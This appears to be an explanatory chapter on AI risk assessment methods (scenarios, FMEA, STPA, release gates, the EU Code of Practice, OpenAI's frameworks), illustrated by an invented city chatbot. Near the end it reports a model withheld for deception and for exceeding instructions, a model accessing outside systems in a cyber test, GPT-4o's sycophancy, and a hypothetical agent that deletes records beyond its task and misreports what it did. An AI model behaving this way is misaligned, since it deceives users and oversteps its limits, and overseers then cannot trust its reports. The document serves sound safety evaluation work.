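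*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* examined whether the method could make safety arguments for the most capable general-purpose models more robust. It concluded that STPA can reveal causes that unstructured analysis may miss, though other systematic methods might find them too and companies may consider STPA too slow. Language models could do some of this work. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), researchers built a tool that uses them this way, then ran STPA on the tool itself. The hazards they found included reports issued with unresolved errors and tampered descriptions that steer the analysis. The city would need to guard against both if it had a model fill in its table of unsafe control actions.

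In a December 2025 paper, Touzet and colleagues define risk modelling as building scenarios that trace the steps from a hazard to a harm, then estimating their likelihood and severity. They argue that a full picture of risk requires scenarios, and that making real trade-offs also requires estimates. They object to treating a model's score on a test of dangerous abilities as a measure of risk, because the score leaves out who would misuse the model, against whom and how. They also warn that people tend to give numbers too much weight, especially numbers that look precise.

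Two companion papers turn this into a procedure. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes a separate model for each scenario and aims to cover the dangers that the EU's Code of Practice calls systemic, such as cyber attacks and loss of control. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to cyber attacks. The researchers first estimate the risk when attackers make little or no use of AI. They then ask experts how much an AI system with a given test score would change each step, and combine the answers in a Monte Carlo simulation. For one scenario, nine cybersecurity experts estimated the changes using the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately and can revise their answers after seeing a summary of the group's. For the other scenarios, the researchers experimented with estimates from language models, and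 one expert checked these estimates for implausible values.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a September workshop report, counts this work among the few publications that have become a foundation for the field. The work's weakest step is getting from a test score to a real attack. There is little historical data for that step, so the results depend heavily on the experts' judgement. The city can still borrow the idea of a baseline. If 120 eligible households a year already give up because of mistakes or queues at the counter, a chatbot that causes 200 to give up adds 80. If 250 already give up at the counter, the same chatbot is an improvement for residents as a whole, though perhaps not for the 74-year-old tenant.

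Touzet and colleagues also looked at how five industries manage risk: nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. All five combine probabilities with some requirements that apply however unlikely the event is. An airliner, for example, must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off. Such guarantees are difficult for advanced AI because developers can't fully explain how their models behave, and the paper calls for research into provably safe systems. The chatbot is an easier case, since the city can put ordinary code around the language model. The city could require every "no" to come with the application form and a caseworker's phone number, without first deciding whether the number of households is 40 or 400.

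## What do scenarios catch that formal methods miss, and the reverse?

The scenarios, the FMEA and the STPA of the housing-aid chatbot all included the cleaner's wrong refusal, but each also included problems that the others lacked. The main reason is that a scenario exercise starts from people, FMEA from functions and STPA from losses. Some of the differences shrink when a team widens its starting point.

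### Three lists for one chatbot

| Problem | Scenario exercise | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cleaner gets a wrong "no" | Found | Found | Found |
| The chatbot reveals other people's case files | Missed | Found | Missed, because neither loss on the list concerns privacy |
| Nobody can appeal against the chatbot's "no" | Partly found: in the carer's story, nobody notices the mistake | Missed | Found in the diagram of who controls what |
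| The 74-year-old tenant has nobody to ask | Found | Missed | Found, because going without aid is on the list of losses |
| The caseworkers stop repairing forms at the counter | Found | Missed | Missed |
| Landlords ask tenants for screenshots | Found | Missed | Missed, because landlords aren't in the diagram |

The chatbot and its problems are invented, so the table illustrates which problems each method leads a team to find and isn't evidence of how well the methods perform. Someone who knew that the chatbot shared a server with the case files could easily have written a story about a leak.

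The methods also differ in practical ways. The times below for FMEA and STPA are based on *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023), in which one researcher spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis of one part of a product. The repeatability entries are judgements, not measurements.

| | Scenario exercise | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A person and a use | A function or a step in a process | A loss that somebody wants to prevent |
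| Harms it finds most easily | Harms to people whom the plan leaves out | Faults in parts and steps | Bad instructions and missing feedback |
| Likelihood | Left out, or guessed afterwards | A score from 1 to 10 | Left out on purpose |
| Repeatability | Low, since it depends on who is in the room | Better for the list of failures than for the scores | Fair, if both teams draw the same diagram |
| Link to a design change | Only if the story includes who could repair the fault | An action for each important failure | A requirement that the team can trace back to a loss |
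| Skill and time | An afternoon, with people who know the users | A day or two per part, with people who know the product | A day or two per part, with someone trained in the method |

### A counter with no row

The FMEA worksheet has no row for closing the counter, because that isn't a function of the chatbot. The closure isn't a failure either, because the city planned it.

The team could get closer by analysing a process instead of a product. Rismani and colleagues did this for a filmmaker who uses an image generator to make a storyboard. They listed seven steps, from thinking of ideas to revising the storyboard after a client's comments, and examined three of them for failures. One failure was that an artist can't type a prompt in their native language.

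The city could similarly list what a resident does: open the chat, read the questions, type the answers, read the reply and apply. The 74-year-old tenant's problem would show up at the second step, because he can't read the questions. But the team would probably blame the lettering and choose a larger font. The worksheet still wouldn't include the conversation he used to have at the counter, because that isn't a step in the new process. To include it, the team would also have to list the old process's steps and treat each one that disappears as a possible failure.

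The STPA includes the tenant only because the team had listed "a household goes without housing aid to which it is entitled" as a loss. If the city had listed only overpayments and bad publicity, the analysis would not have linked closing the counter to any hazard. The diagram includes the caseworkers as controllers, but no step of the analysis leads to the damage to their work because nobody listed it as a loss.

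A scenario exercise can find both cases in a few minutes if a caseworker is in the room. But the team can't show that its set of stories is complete. Another team might write six different ones, and the most vivid story may get more attention than the most common problem.

Formal methods only partly solve this. A reviewer can look for gaps in an STPA diagram or empty cells in an ethical matrix, but can't use either to find people the team left out. FMEA ranks risks by score, but it gave the same score to slow answers and leaked medical letters. The city shouldn't trust either method's ranking without some counting.

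### Both methods on an image generator

*Beyond the ML Model* comes closer to a real comparison of FMEA and STPA than the chatbot example does. The researchers applied both to three stages of a text-to-image product: preparing the training data, combining the image model with filters for prompts and pictures, and using the finished product. They didn't adapt either method to look for social or ethical problems. They gathered information through workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who develop or evaluate such models.

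| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the models | 14 | 16 |
| Using the product | 11 | 9 |

Both columns add up to 47, but this doesn't mean the methods did equally well. A failure mode and an unsafe control action are different things, several entries can describe the same problem, and the researchers didn't try to make the lists exhaustive.

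Of the 22 failure modes in the first stage, 12 had clear social or ethical implications, so an FMEA isn't limited to technical faults. Both methods also revealed a problem that the researchers hadn't seen discussed for image generators. A filter meant to remove non-English text might also remove new English words, or words that only some groups use. New words often come from marginalised groups, so the product might not respond correctly to prompts from artists in those groups.

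STPA also found problems between teams. For instance, the ethics staff might send their requirements for the filters too late for the product team to use. In another case, the product team never saw the results of the filter that checks finished images, so it could set the wrong limits for the image model. An FMEA that goes through the filters one by one is unlikely to find either problem. At the city, a similar problem might be that a caseworker's correction to the Portuguese version reaches the programmers a week after launch.

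The study has important limits as a comparison. The same researcher led all six analyses using the same information, so ideas could easily have carried over from one to another. Four of the researchers had used the methods in training or in industry, but none had ten years' experience in safety engineering. They checked their results against published concerns about image generators, which can confirm that a problem is plausible but can't reveal what both methods missed. They didn't run a separate scenario exercise for comparison, although their workshops with artists included a discussion of harms, which partly served the same purpose.

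The paper's STPA likely overlooked artists' loss of income. It used six losses: creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. The background section mentions artists' fears for their livelihoods, but income isn't on the list. If an image generator works so well that clients stop hiring a filmmaker, that harm is hard to place under any of the six. The caseworkers were missed because of the same gap, which occurred here even though the researchers had talked to artists.

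### Thirty practitioners' first impressions

A year earlier, the same group had published interviews with people who might use these methods at work. Between June and August 2022, Rismani and colleagues spoke to 30 practitioners at six companies, all of whom assessed, managed or researched the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Eleven were researchers, nine analysts or advisers, eight managers and two engineers.

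Most interviews lasted an hour. The interviewer first asked how the practitioners handled risk, then introduced each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA as examples. After each introduction, they discussed the method for about ten minutes. The interviewer alternated which method came first. Two people ran out of time and discussed only one.

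Many of the practitioners already did something like a scenario exercise. They brainstormed possible harms, imagined best and worst cases, and consulted affected communities when they had the money. But they had no standard procedure, and colleagues from different fields didn't always mean the same thing by risk. One product manager said that sociologists think in terms of harm, while engineers think in terms of failure.

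They valued the structure of both methods most. Many liked FMEA's fixed order of function, failure, effect, cause and detection, which they thought could guide the exercises they already ran. They also liked that STPA starts from stakeholders and what stakeholders value. A research scientist thought it would also help an evaluator see several points to intervene.

They had reservations about both methods. One research scientist called FMEA "very agnostic to the socio-technical context at first glance", and many thought an analyst would need to understand the relevant social issues before starting. An ethicist warned that drawing society as a system means "choosing proxies for social phenomena", and that these proxies will always be inadequate. Others doubted that either method would work for a system with no fixed use, such as a large language model, or for a model that doesn't divide neatly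 into functions. When they discussed FMEA's "effect" column, they asked whose interests should count, since a failure can hurt users, society or the company.

A research scientist described the difficulty of estimating likelihood in existing assessments: "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely". FMEA would not remove this uncertainty, because its occurrence score requires the same estimate. STPA avoids the problem by leaving likelihood out, but someone still has to decide which findings to address first.

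Several interviewees expected companies to resist the methods. One product manager said they were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that firms might have to hire a new type of person. STPA seemed to need more preparation than FMEA, because some people already knew procedures similar to FMEA and found STPA's terms unfamiliar.

The researchers add that a team can't use either formal method to answer the question "is this a good technology for society?" For software that classifies people by gender, an FMEA or STPA might make it marginally safer, but wouldn't address the objection that this judgement shouldn't be automated at all. Similarly, the city could use both methods to make its chatbot more accurate without anyone asking whether a form that requires fewer documents would help more people. A scenario exercise doesn't settle that question either, but the team can write a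 story in which the city shortens the form instead of building the chatbot, and then compare the two options.

These interviews record only first impressions. The practitioners had no expertise in safety engineering, and they discussed applying the methods without carrying out an analysis. They barely reached STPA's last step, where analysts write the loss scenarios. The study therefore shows why people might want to use the methods, but not whether they would find more harms with them. A less encouraging earlier study of eight participants, by Martelaro and others, concluded that existing hazard analysis tools can't readily support machine learning, according to Rismani and colleagues.

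### Adding the people affected

Buçinca and colleagues chose an ethical matrix over FMEA so that the AHA! system would cover the people affected. Their opening example is an algorithm the British government used in August 2020 to predict students' scores in exams that the pandemic had cancelled. About 40 per cent of students got lower grades than expected, and poorer students suffered disproportionately. The government withdrew the grades after protests, but families were already appealing, and universities had to cope with unexpected numbers of new students. An FMEA team would have listed a wrong grade as a failure and its effect on the student. A team using an ethical matrix with a row for universities would also have had to consider what happens when thousands of grades change after admissions have begun.

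This is a good argument for adding stakeholders, but Buçinca and colleagues didn't test it, because nobody in their study used FMEA. Their matrix and the FMEA worksheet both cover only errors, so a team would need to add "works as intended" to each.

### Scenario analysis as a standard technique

The division between scenarios and formal methods is less clear in the standards that risk managers use. *Risk management* (2019), international standard 31010 from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), puts scenario analysis and FMEA in the same group of techniques for identifying risk. It doesn't list STPA, but the omission doesn't mean much, since the 2009 edition warned that a method could be valid without being in the standard.

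The 2009 edition, now superseded, also rated each technique. Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2011) reproduces its ratings:

| Task | Scenario analysis | FMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | Strongly applicable | Strongly applicable |
| Analysing consequences | Strongly applicable | Strongly applicable |
| Estimating probability | Applicable | Strongly applicable |
| Estimating the level of risk | Applicable | Strongly applicable |
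| Evaluating the risk | Applicable | Strongly applicable |

These ratings are a committee's opinion. FMEA's ratings for probability look generous, given how much the hospital teams in Shebl and colleagues' study differed from the staff who reported incidents.

The standard's scenario analysis is also closer to Wack's planning at Shell than to the cleaner's story. A team ranks trends by importance and uncertainty, writes a story that leads from the present to each possible future, and tests its plan against every story. It then chooses early signs to watch for, which for the city might include the first letting agent who asks for a screenshot. The 2009 text recommends the technique when gains and losses fall on different groups, as they do with the chatbot, where a clerk gets an answer in two minutes and the elderly tenant gets none. It also warns that scenarios may rest on speculative data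 and that unrealistic results "may not be recognized as such".

Another technique in the standard, the Structured What If Technique (SWIFT), is even harder to tell apart from a scenario exercise. It began as a simpler way to study hazards at chemical plants. A facilitator prepares a list of prompts and asks a team questions starting with phrases such as "what if" or "has anyone ever". The team describes each risk, its causes and consequences, and the existing controls, then ranks the actions needed. If the city's team did this with its stories, it would have a formal assessment made largely of scenarios. The formal assessment and the scenario exercise would then differ only in whether somebody who wasn't in the room could follow how the team got from the product to the risk.

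### A scenario method for the EU's AI Act

In *AI Risk Assessment*, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024) propose a method that combines scenarios with scores. They object that the EU's AI Act, which they studied in draft, sorts systems into unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk mainly by field of use, so two systems in the same field can face the same rules even if one is much more dangerous. They would let a system's risk category vary with the circumstances.

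Their scenarios are sets of conditions rather than stories. They borrow the parts from research on climate risk, including the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change:

| Part | Meaning | Invented entry for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A source of possible harm | It multiplies one month's pay by twelve |
| Exposure | The people, goods and rights that the hazard could affect | Households entitled to aid |
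| Vulnerability | Whatever makes them easier to harm | Irregular pay, limited English or poor eyesight |
| Response | Existing measures that reduce the risk | Caseworkers at the counter |

The analyst also considers how these parts interact. Two factors can add up or make each other worse, as when a resident with limited English reads a question without a note. One factor can also cause another. Once the counter closes, for example, the office stops hearing about mistakes, so nobody corrects the question. The method also covers risks from outside the system, such as unclear liability, and risks that regulation creates. If a regulator banned the chatbot, a carer who works nights might lose her only way to get an answer.

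The "response" row makes this method better than an ordinary FMEA at identifying the risk from closing the counter. When the city closes the counter, it removes a safeguard, so the risk goes up even though the chatbot's software hasn't changed.

The scoring is weaker. The analyst rates severity in five levels and likelihood in five bands, then looks up the risk category in a matrix. The lowest likelihood band runs from 0 to 20 per cent, so a one-in-10,000 chance and a one-in-six chance get the same rating. The matrix also doesn't specify a unit for likelihood, such as per enquiry or per year. Suppose the chatbot wrongly refuses 2 per cent of enquiries and the city rates the harm as serious. The risk is minimal when judged per enquiry but unacceptable when judged over a year with 40,000 enquiries, because at least one wrong refusal is then almost certain.

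Novelli and colleagues then test whether the category is proportionate, using a simplified formula from the legal theorist Robert Alexy:

weight = (I × Wx) ÷ (C × Wy)

I is how much the category's restrictions interfere with the value the system serves, such as public safety. C is how important it is in this case to protect a competing value, such as privacy. Wx and Wy are the general importance of the two values. The suggested scores are 1, 2, 4 and 16, and a result between 1 and 4 means the category is proportionate.

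In their example, a court uses software to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. With I = 16 and the other three scores at 4, the result is 4, just within the range. If Wy falls one step, from 4 to 2, the result is 8 and the analyst should reconsider the category. The authors concede that nobody can fix the value of fundamental rights in advance, and they use the numbers partly for clarity. But the verdict still depends on an arbitrary choice of scores, a problem the formula shares with FMEA's Risk Priority Number.

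They think the method is most practical for companies that want to challenge a "high risk" label or run their own risk management. They also admit that such detailed assessments could complicate the Act's procedures and discourage some companies from using AI in the short run. The city could use the four-part table without the formula. The table takes little time to fill in, and the team can repeat it whenever a safeguard is added or removed.

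### Stories first, then causes, then numbers

It makes sense for the city to start with scenarios, because both FMEA and STPA depend on lists that somebody has to write first. Buçinca and colleagues describe finding harms as a first step, before a team looks for root causes, weighs costs and benefits, and decides on remedies. Rismani and colleagues suggest starting STPA earlier than FMEA, because changing how a system's parts interact is often harder than changing one part. Neither group tested the order.

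1. **Turn stories into losses.** The team and the caseworkers write scenarios and ask what each person loses. The elderly tenant's story adds "a resident can no longer ask a person for help" to the list, and the caseworkers' story adds the loss of skilled work.
2. **Trace the causes with STPA.** The team draws the whole housing-aid service and examines each control action, including the city's decision to close the counter. One unsafe action is to close it before anyone has checked whether the people who use it can manage the chat. This leads to a requirement that the city can test during a trial.
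3. **Check the parts with FMEA.** Once the team has settled the design, it lists failures in the eligibility calculation, the translations and the shared server. If the city adds a phone line for people who can't use the chat, the line gets its own rows.
4. **Estimate only what a decision depends on.** The finance director needs to know how many residents rely on the counter, so the team counts visits and interviews some of the visitors.
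5. **Take the results back to the people who know the users.** A caseworker may point out that the new phone line is open only while the hotel cleaner is at work. That gives the team another story and perhaps another requirement.

Each analysis takes 10 to 12 hours, plus the time to collect information, so a small team can't analyse every part of the service. The stories help the team choose which ones to pick. In the city's case, an STPA of the service and an FMEA of the eligibility calculation would cover most of the harms people have described so far.

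If the scenarios come first, the formal analysis may only elaborate on them. None of the city's scenarios mentioned the case files, so an STPA based only on those scenarios would miss the leak too. The analyst could instead list losses before reading the scenarios, then combine that list with the losses the scenarios describe. Similarly, the programmers could list the chatbot's functions and connections whether or not a scenario involves them.

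## How does a scenario affect the decision to ship?

A risk scenario can stop a launch only if someone turns it into a condition that the product could fail to meet. Reviewers check that condition at a release gate, which the product must pass before it reaches a wider group of users. The housing-aid chatbot could have one gate before city staff try it, another before a few hundred invited residents do, and a last one before it opens to everyone.

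### The cleaner's story at the gate

The table follows the story of the hotel cleaner's wrong "no" from the workshop to the launch and beyond. All the entries are invented.

| What the story becomes | Entry for the chatbot | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| A design requirement | The chatbot asks whether pay changes from month to month and, if so, asks for the past year's pay | Everyone agrees that the story is worrying, and the programmers change nothing |
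| A test with a pass mark | 100 eligible residents with irregular pay try the chatbot, and at most two get a wrong "no" | The programmers add the question, but nobody finds out that residents misunderstand it |
| A named owner | The product manager, who can postpone the launch | Each person assumes that somebody else is arranging the test |
| A launch condition | The chatbot stays closed to the public until it passes | The chatbot fails on Thursday and opens on Monday as planned |
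| A signal to monitor | Each month a caseworker phones 50 refused residents with irregular pay; if more than three qualified, the chatbot stops refusing such people and sends them to a caseworker | The income limits change in April, the chatbot keeps using the old ones, and nobody notices |

The test is the hardest part to get right. Testing with old files would be quickest, but a clerk entering them knows what the new question means and has a year of payslips to hand. The cleaner, answering on her phone between rooms, may say that her pay doesn't change, because her hourly rate is always the same. Only a test with residents would reveal this misunderstanding. Caseworkers could ask people at the counter to try the chatbot first and then check its answer. About 900 successful applicants a year have irregular pay, so finding 100 of them would take roughly six weeks.

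Even then, a pass is not proof. If p is the true share of these residents whom the chatbot wrongly refuses, its chance of passing is:

P(pass) = Σ C(100, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 0, 1 and 2

Here C(100, k) is the number of ways to pick k residents out of 100. A chatbot that wrongly refuses 15 per cent of residents, as the prototype did when the clerk entered each household's busiest month, would almost never pass. One that wrongly refuses 5 per cent would pass about one time in eight, and one that wrongly refuses 1 per cent would fail about one time in thirteen. The team should choose the pass mark before it sees any results, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose whichever number lets it launch.

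The scenario's owner needs the power to delay the launch. If a junior analyst without that power reported that three residents got a wrong answer when the limit was two, a manager with a deadline could dismiss the difference as too small to matter.

The monthly calls would give a better signal than the chatbot's log, which is no use here because it records the cleaner as an ordinary refusal. If one in ten of the refused residents with irregular pay qualifies, 50 calls a month would find more than three who qualify in about three months out of four. But the caseworker can only phone people who have left a number, and under the city's original plan the chatbot keeps no contact details. The team has to settle this before launch, because it can't go back and ask for the numbers later.

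### A gate for closing the counter

The chatbot could pass every one of these gates and still harm the 74-year-old tenant as the scenario describes. The counter is open on launch day, so a reviewer could honestly write "no effect, residents can still speak to a caseworker". Two months later the city closes the counter, but nobody holds a review because the software doesn't change that day.

The counter's closure therefore needs its own gate, owned by the finance director. The gate could require the counter to stay open two mornings a week until 18 out of 20 regular visitors over 70 have got an answer from the chatbot or a phone line without help.

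Microsoft's internal rules would require a new assessment after some later changes of this kind. Under the 2022 version of its *Responsible AI Standard*, a team completes an impact assessment and has reviewers approve it before development starts. The team updates the assessment at least once a year, when it adds an intended use, and before each new release stage. The form includes sections on stakeholders, misuse, and what happens to people when the system fails. But closing a counter is neither a new use nor a release stage, and a chatbot's supplier may not hear about it, so the city itself would have to require an update when a counter closes.

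### Scenarios in the EU's Code of Practice

Companies that make the most advanced AI models can follow a more formal version of this sequence in the EU. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for them to show that they comply with part of the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely through society. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The chapter doesn't cover ordinary products, so the city would have no duties under it even if its chatbot ran on one of these models.

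The Code defines a systemic risk scenario as "a scenario in which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialise". This definition is much looser than the template for the home carer's story, because a company could meet it without describing who gets hurt or who could have prevented it. Companies must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others.

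Suppose a company worries that a criminal gang could use its new model to shut down a hospital's computers. Under the Code, the story would lead to a decision like this:

1. **Write the scenario (Measure 2.2).** The company describes the attack. It has to write scenarios for every systemic risk it has identified, but the Code leaves the number and the level of detail to what is "appropriate".
2. **Model the risk (Measure 3.3).** Building on the scenario, the company sets out the steps from the model to the harm, such as finding a weakness, getting in and locking the files. It also tests the model (Measure 3.2), which may show which steps the gang could now do faster.
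3. **Estimate it (Measure 3.4).** The company estimates the probability and severity of the harm. It may use numbers, a risk matrix with all the weaknesses that Cox described, or a single word such as "moderate".
4. **Judge it (Measure 4.1).** The company compares the result with criteria that it has already set, leaving a safety margin for mistakes in the tests and for safeguards that people get around.
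5. **Release the model or hold it back (Measure 4.2).** The company goes ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise it restricts or withholds the model, adds safeguards, and repeats the assessment.

The scenario also determines how hard testers must work to draw out the model's abilities. An appendix to the Code requires them to be at least as good at this as the attackers in the scenario would be. If the attacker is a bored teenager, testers need only the tools a teenager would have, but a gang with programmers and money requires much more work. A reviewer should therefore question the choice of attacker before looking at any scores.

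Another appendix gives companies a reason not to think too hard about new scenarios. A company can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one, which excuses it from requirements including independent outside testing for the risk in question. One condition is that the company doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different scenario, and a company that thinks of nothing new meets it. The new model also can't score noticeably higher than the old one on relevant tests, the company can't know of any difference that would materially raise the risk, and it has to justify the claim to the EU's AI Office.

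Measure 4.1 ties scenarios least closely to the decision to ship. For the four risks on the fixed list, companies must define tiers by what a model can do, but they can choose whether to use risk estimates in those tiers. A company could write excellent scenarios, estimate how likely they are, and then decide mostly on test scores. Touzet and colleagues' objection to treating test scores as a measure of risk applies here.

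The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. So there has been little time to see how the Commission treats a company whose risk scenarios lack detail.

### How OpenAI applies the Code

OpenAI (2026) announced its public response to the Code on 28 May 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes developing risk scenarios, testing the company's models against the specific threats in them, and sorting the results into tiers. For cyber attacks, a model reaches the second tier if, for example, it substantially helps a small organisation by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the third if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems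 without human help.

OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having reached a new tier when it couldn't rule that out. It doesn't deploy a model whose remaining risk is above the acceptable level. It also records the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its reasons for release, much as the city's team decides in advance how many wrong refusals should make it change the chatbot.

The framework's examples of severe harm are more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. The harm in the city's case would be much smaller. If the chatbot led to 200 evictions at $20,000 each, the total would be $4 million.

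A company can identify a risk scenario without publishing a threshold for blocking a release over it, as OpenAI has done with manipulation. It lists influence operations and election interference among the dangers, but is still at an early stage of working out how to assess them, and thinks monitoring after release may deal with them better than testing beforehand. Its public framework gives no tiers for manipulation, although the Code requires measurable ones for this risk. That framework is a summary, and the version that goes to the AI Office may contain more.

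OpenAI may be right about monitoring, because whether a model changes an election depends on who uses it and what voters already believe, and testers can't reproduce either in a laboratory. But monitoring begins after release, so a company that relies on it needs to decide beforehand what evidence would lead it to withdraw the model.

### The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

If the city were in the EU, its chatbot would more likely come under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include those that public authorities use to judge who qualifies for essential benefits.

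Article 9 requires the supplier to manage risks throughout the system's life. The supplier must consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use, and test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. Article 27 requires a public body to assess how the system will affect people's fundamental rights before first using it. The body must describe which groups the system is likely to affect, what harms they face, how humans will oversee the system, and what the body will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain.

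Neither article explicitly requires scenarios, but using them would make it easier for a team to comply with both. The cleaner's story fits Article 9 because the supplier can find the fault and test the repair. The tenant's story fits Article 27 better because his problem comes from how the city uses the chatbot. A supplier who didn't know about the counter could comply with Article 9 without considering him.

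The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for both duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them for this kind of system to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A public body should check the timetable in force before relying on either date.

### Reviews and safety cases

The people who know most about a risk may not be the ones who decide whether to accept it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rulebook for severe risks, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reads one report on whether a model has reached a dangerous threshold and another on the safeguards, then advises on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions.

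An advisory group normally only makes a recommendation, and the person who decides whether to ship has to weigh the risk against everything else. That person can ship the product against the group's advice, even when the scenario has a requirement, a test and an owner. The recommendation does at least make it clear who overruled whom.

This arrangement dates from April 2025 and may change. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An unreleased model had accessed outside systems during an internal cyber test, and the company paused its largest planned training run of one type while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate precautions for research, internal use, and public release, and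 requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Early review makes sense for these models because one that can break into other systems may do damage before any customer uses it.

OpenAI also wants these decisions to rest on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about a system's risks. Engineers already use them in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls them an aspiration and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as they are in those fields would be hard.

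A very small safety case for the chatbot might claim that residents with irregular pay rarely get a wrong "no". The evidence is that only one of 100 residents got one in the test. The argument assumes that people at the counter answer the questions as they would at home. A caseworker could challenge this assumption with a scenario in which people at the counter ask a caseworker what "irregular pay" means, but people at home guess. The team would then have to repeat the test with nobody there to ask. A scenario like this is useful to reviewers because it leads to a particular test, which makes it harder to dismiss than a vague doubt about the evidence.

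### What the tests on GPT-6.1 Astra decided

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. According to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), the model was due to appear in ChatGPT and in Codex, the company's programming tool, and to handle more complex tasks with less human help. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for directions.

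OpenAI based its decision in this case on test results. A scenario about a deceptive model couldn't have settled the matter, because anyone can write one about any model, including those OpenAI has released. The company needed evidence that this model behaved badly enough to fall short of its standard.

Testers can't look for a behaviour that nobody has thought of, and scenarios can help them think of one. Imagine that a shop owner asks an AI agent to remove duplicate entries from a customer list. The agent also deletes every customer who hasn't bought anything for a year, then reports that it has removed the duplicates. A tester could check for this behaviour by giving the model a task with a clear limit, making it convenient to go past the limit, and comparing its report with what it did. This example only illustrates the process, because The News International and Ray don't describe the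 scenarios behind OpenAI's tests.

The scenario also helps people interpret the score. Suppose the model exceeds its instructions in 2 per cent of tasks. A manager can't tell whether that is tolerable without knowing what the model does in those cases, because an extra comma in a report and a thousand missing customer records would both count.

### Two releases that went wrong

When a product harms people after launch, the team may have failed to imagine the harm, imagined it but not tested for it, or launched despite a warning. The remedy depends on which happened. For example, more scenario workshops won't help a company whose managers ignore the findings of the ones it already holds.

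On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so many people could have taken bad advice in those three days.

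OpenAI's update had passed its tests. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI's testers had instructions to check tone and style, but none about sycophancy. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off". OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. Users liked the new version, and OpenAI launched it.

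Researchers at Anthropic had published a study of sycophancy in language models in 2023. So this looks mainly like a harm that the field had foreseen and OpenAI hadn't tested for, made worse by the decision to put good ratings ahead of the testers' unease. The ratings were a poor guide because people tend to like being agreed with. *OpenAI rolls back sycophantic GPT-4o update*, another DeepLearning.AI summary, reports that the update included a new training signal based on user feedback, which probably amplified the problem. OpenAI was therefore checking for the fault with the same kind of approval that had probably helped cause it.

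A scenario might have strengthened the testers' case. An impression that the model is "slightly off" is hard to defend in a meeting against a favourable chart. The testers could have described a man who writes at two in the morning that he is going to resign and tell his brother what he really thinks of him, and a chatbot that congratulates him on his courage. Someone could then have run a few hundred similar conversations through the old and new versions and counted how often each encouraged the user. OpenAI might still have launched, but it would have had to overrule measured evidence to do so.

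Afterwards, OpenAI decided to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, and added an "alpha" testing phase. Judged by the city's table, OpenAI had acted quickly on a signal after release, but it had no test with a pass mark and had not treated its testers' doubts as a launch condition.

The second case concerns Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In January 2026, people were using its image editing on the social network X to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised pictures. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, and the European Commission opened investigations that month. Both wanted to know whether X had assessed the risks before introducing the feature.

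This harm was very likely foreseeable. Six months earlier, the European Commission's Code had listed child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images as examples of risks to consider. A team that went through the feature with a list of stakeholders would also have reached the person in the photograph, who may never have used Grok, within minutes. Either X and xAI didn't test for the harm properly, or they knew about it and launched anyway. The regulators' question about prior assessment bears on which of these happened. If a dated assessment exists and contains the scenario, the companies have to explain what they did about it. If none exists, they skipped a step they would have taken had they followed any of the published toolkits.

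### Comparing a story with and without a safeguard

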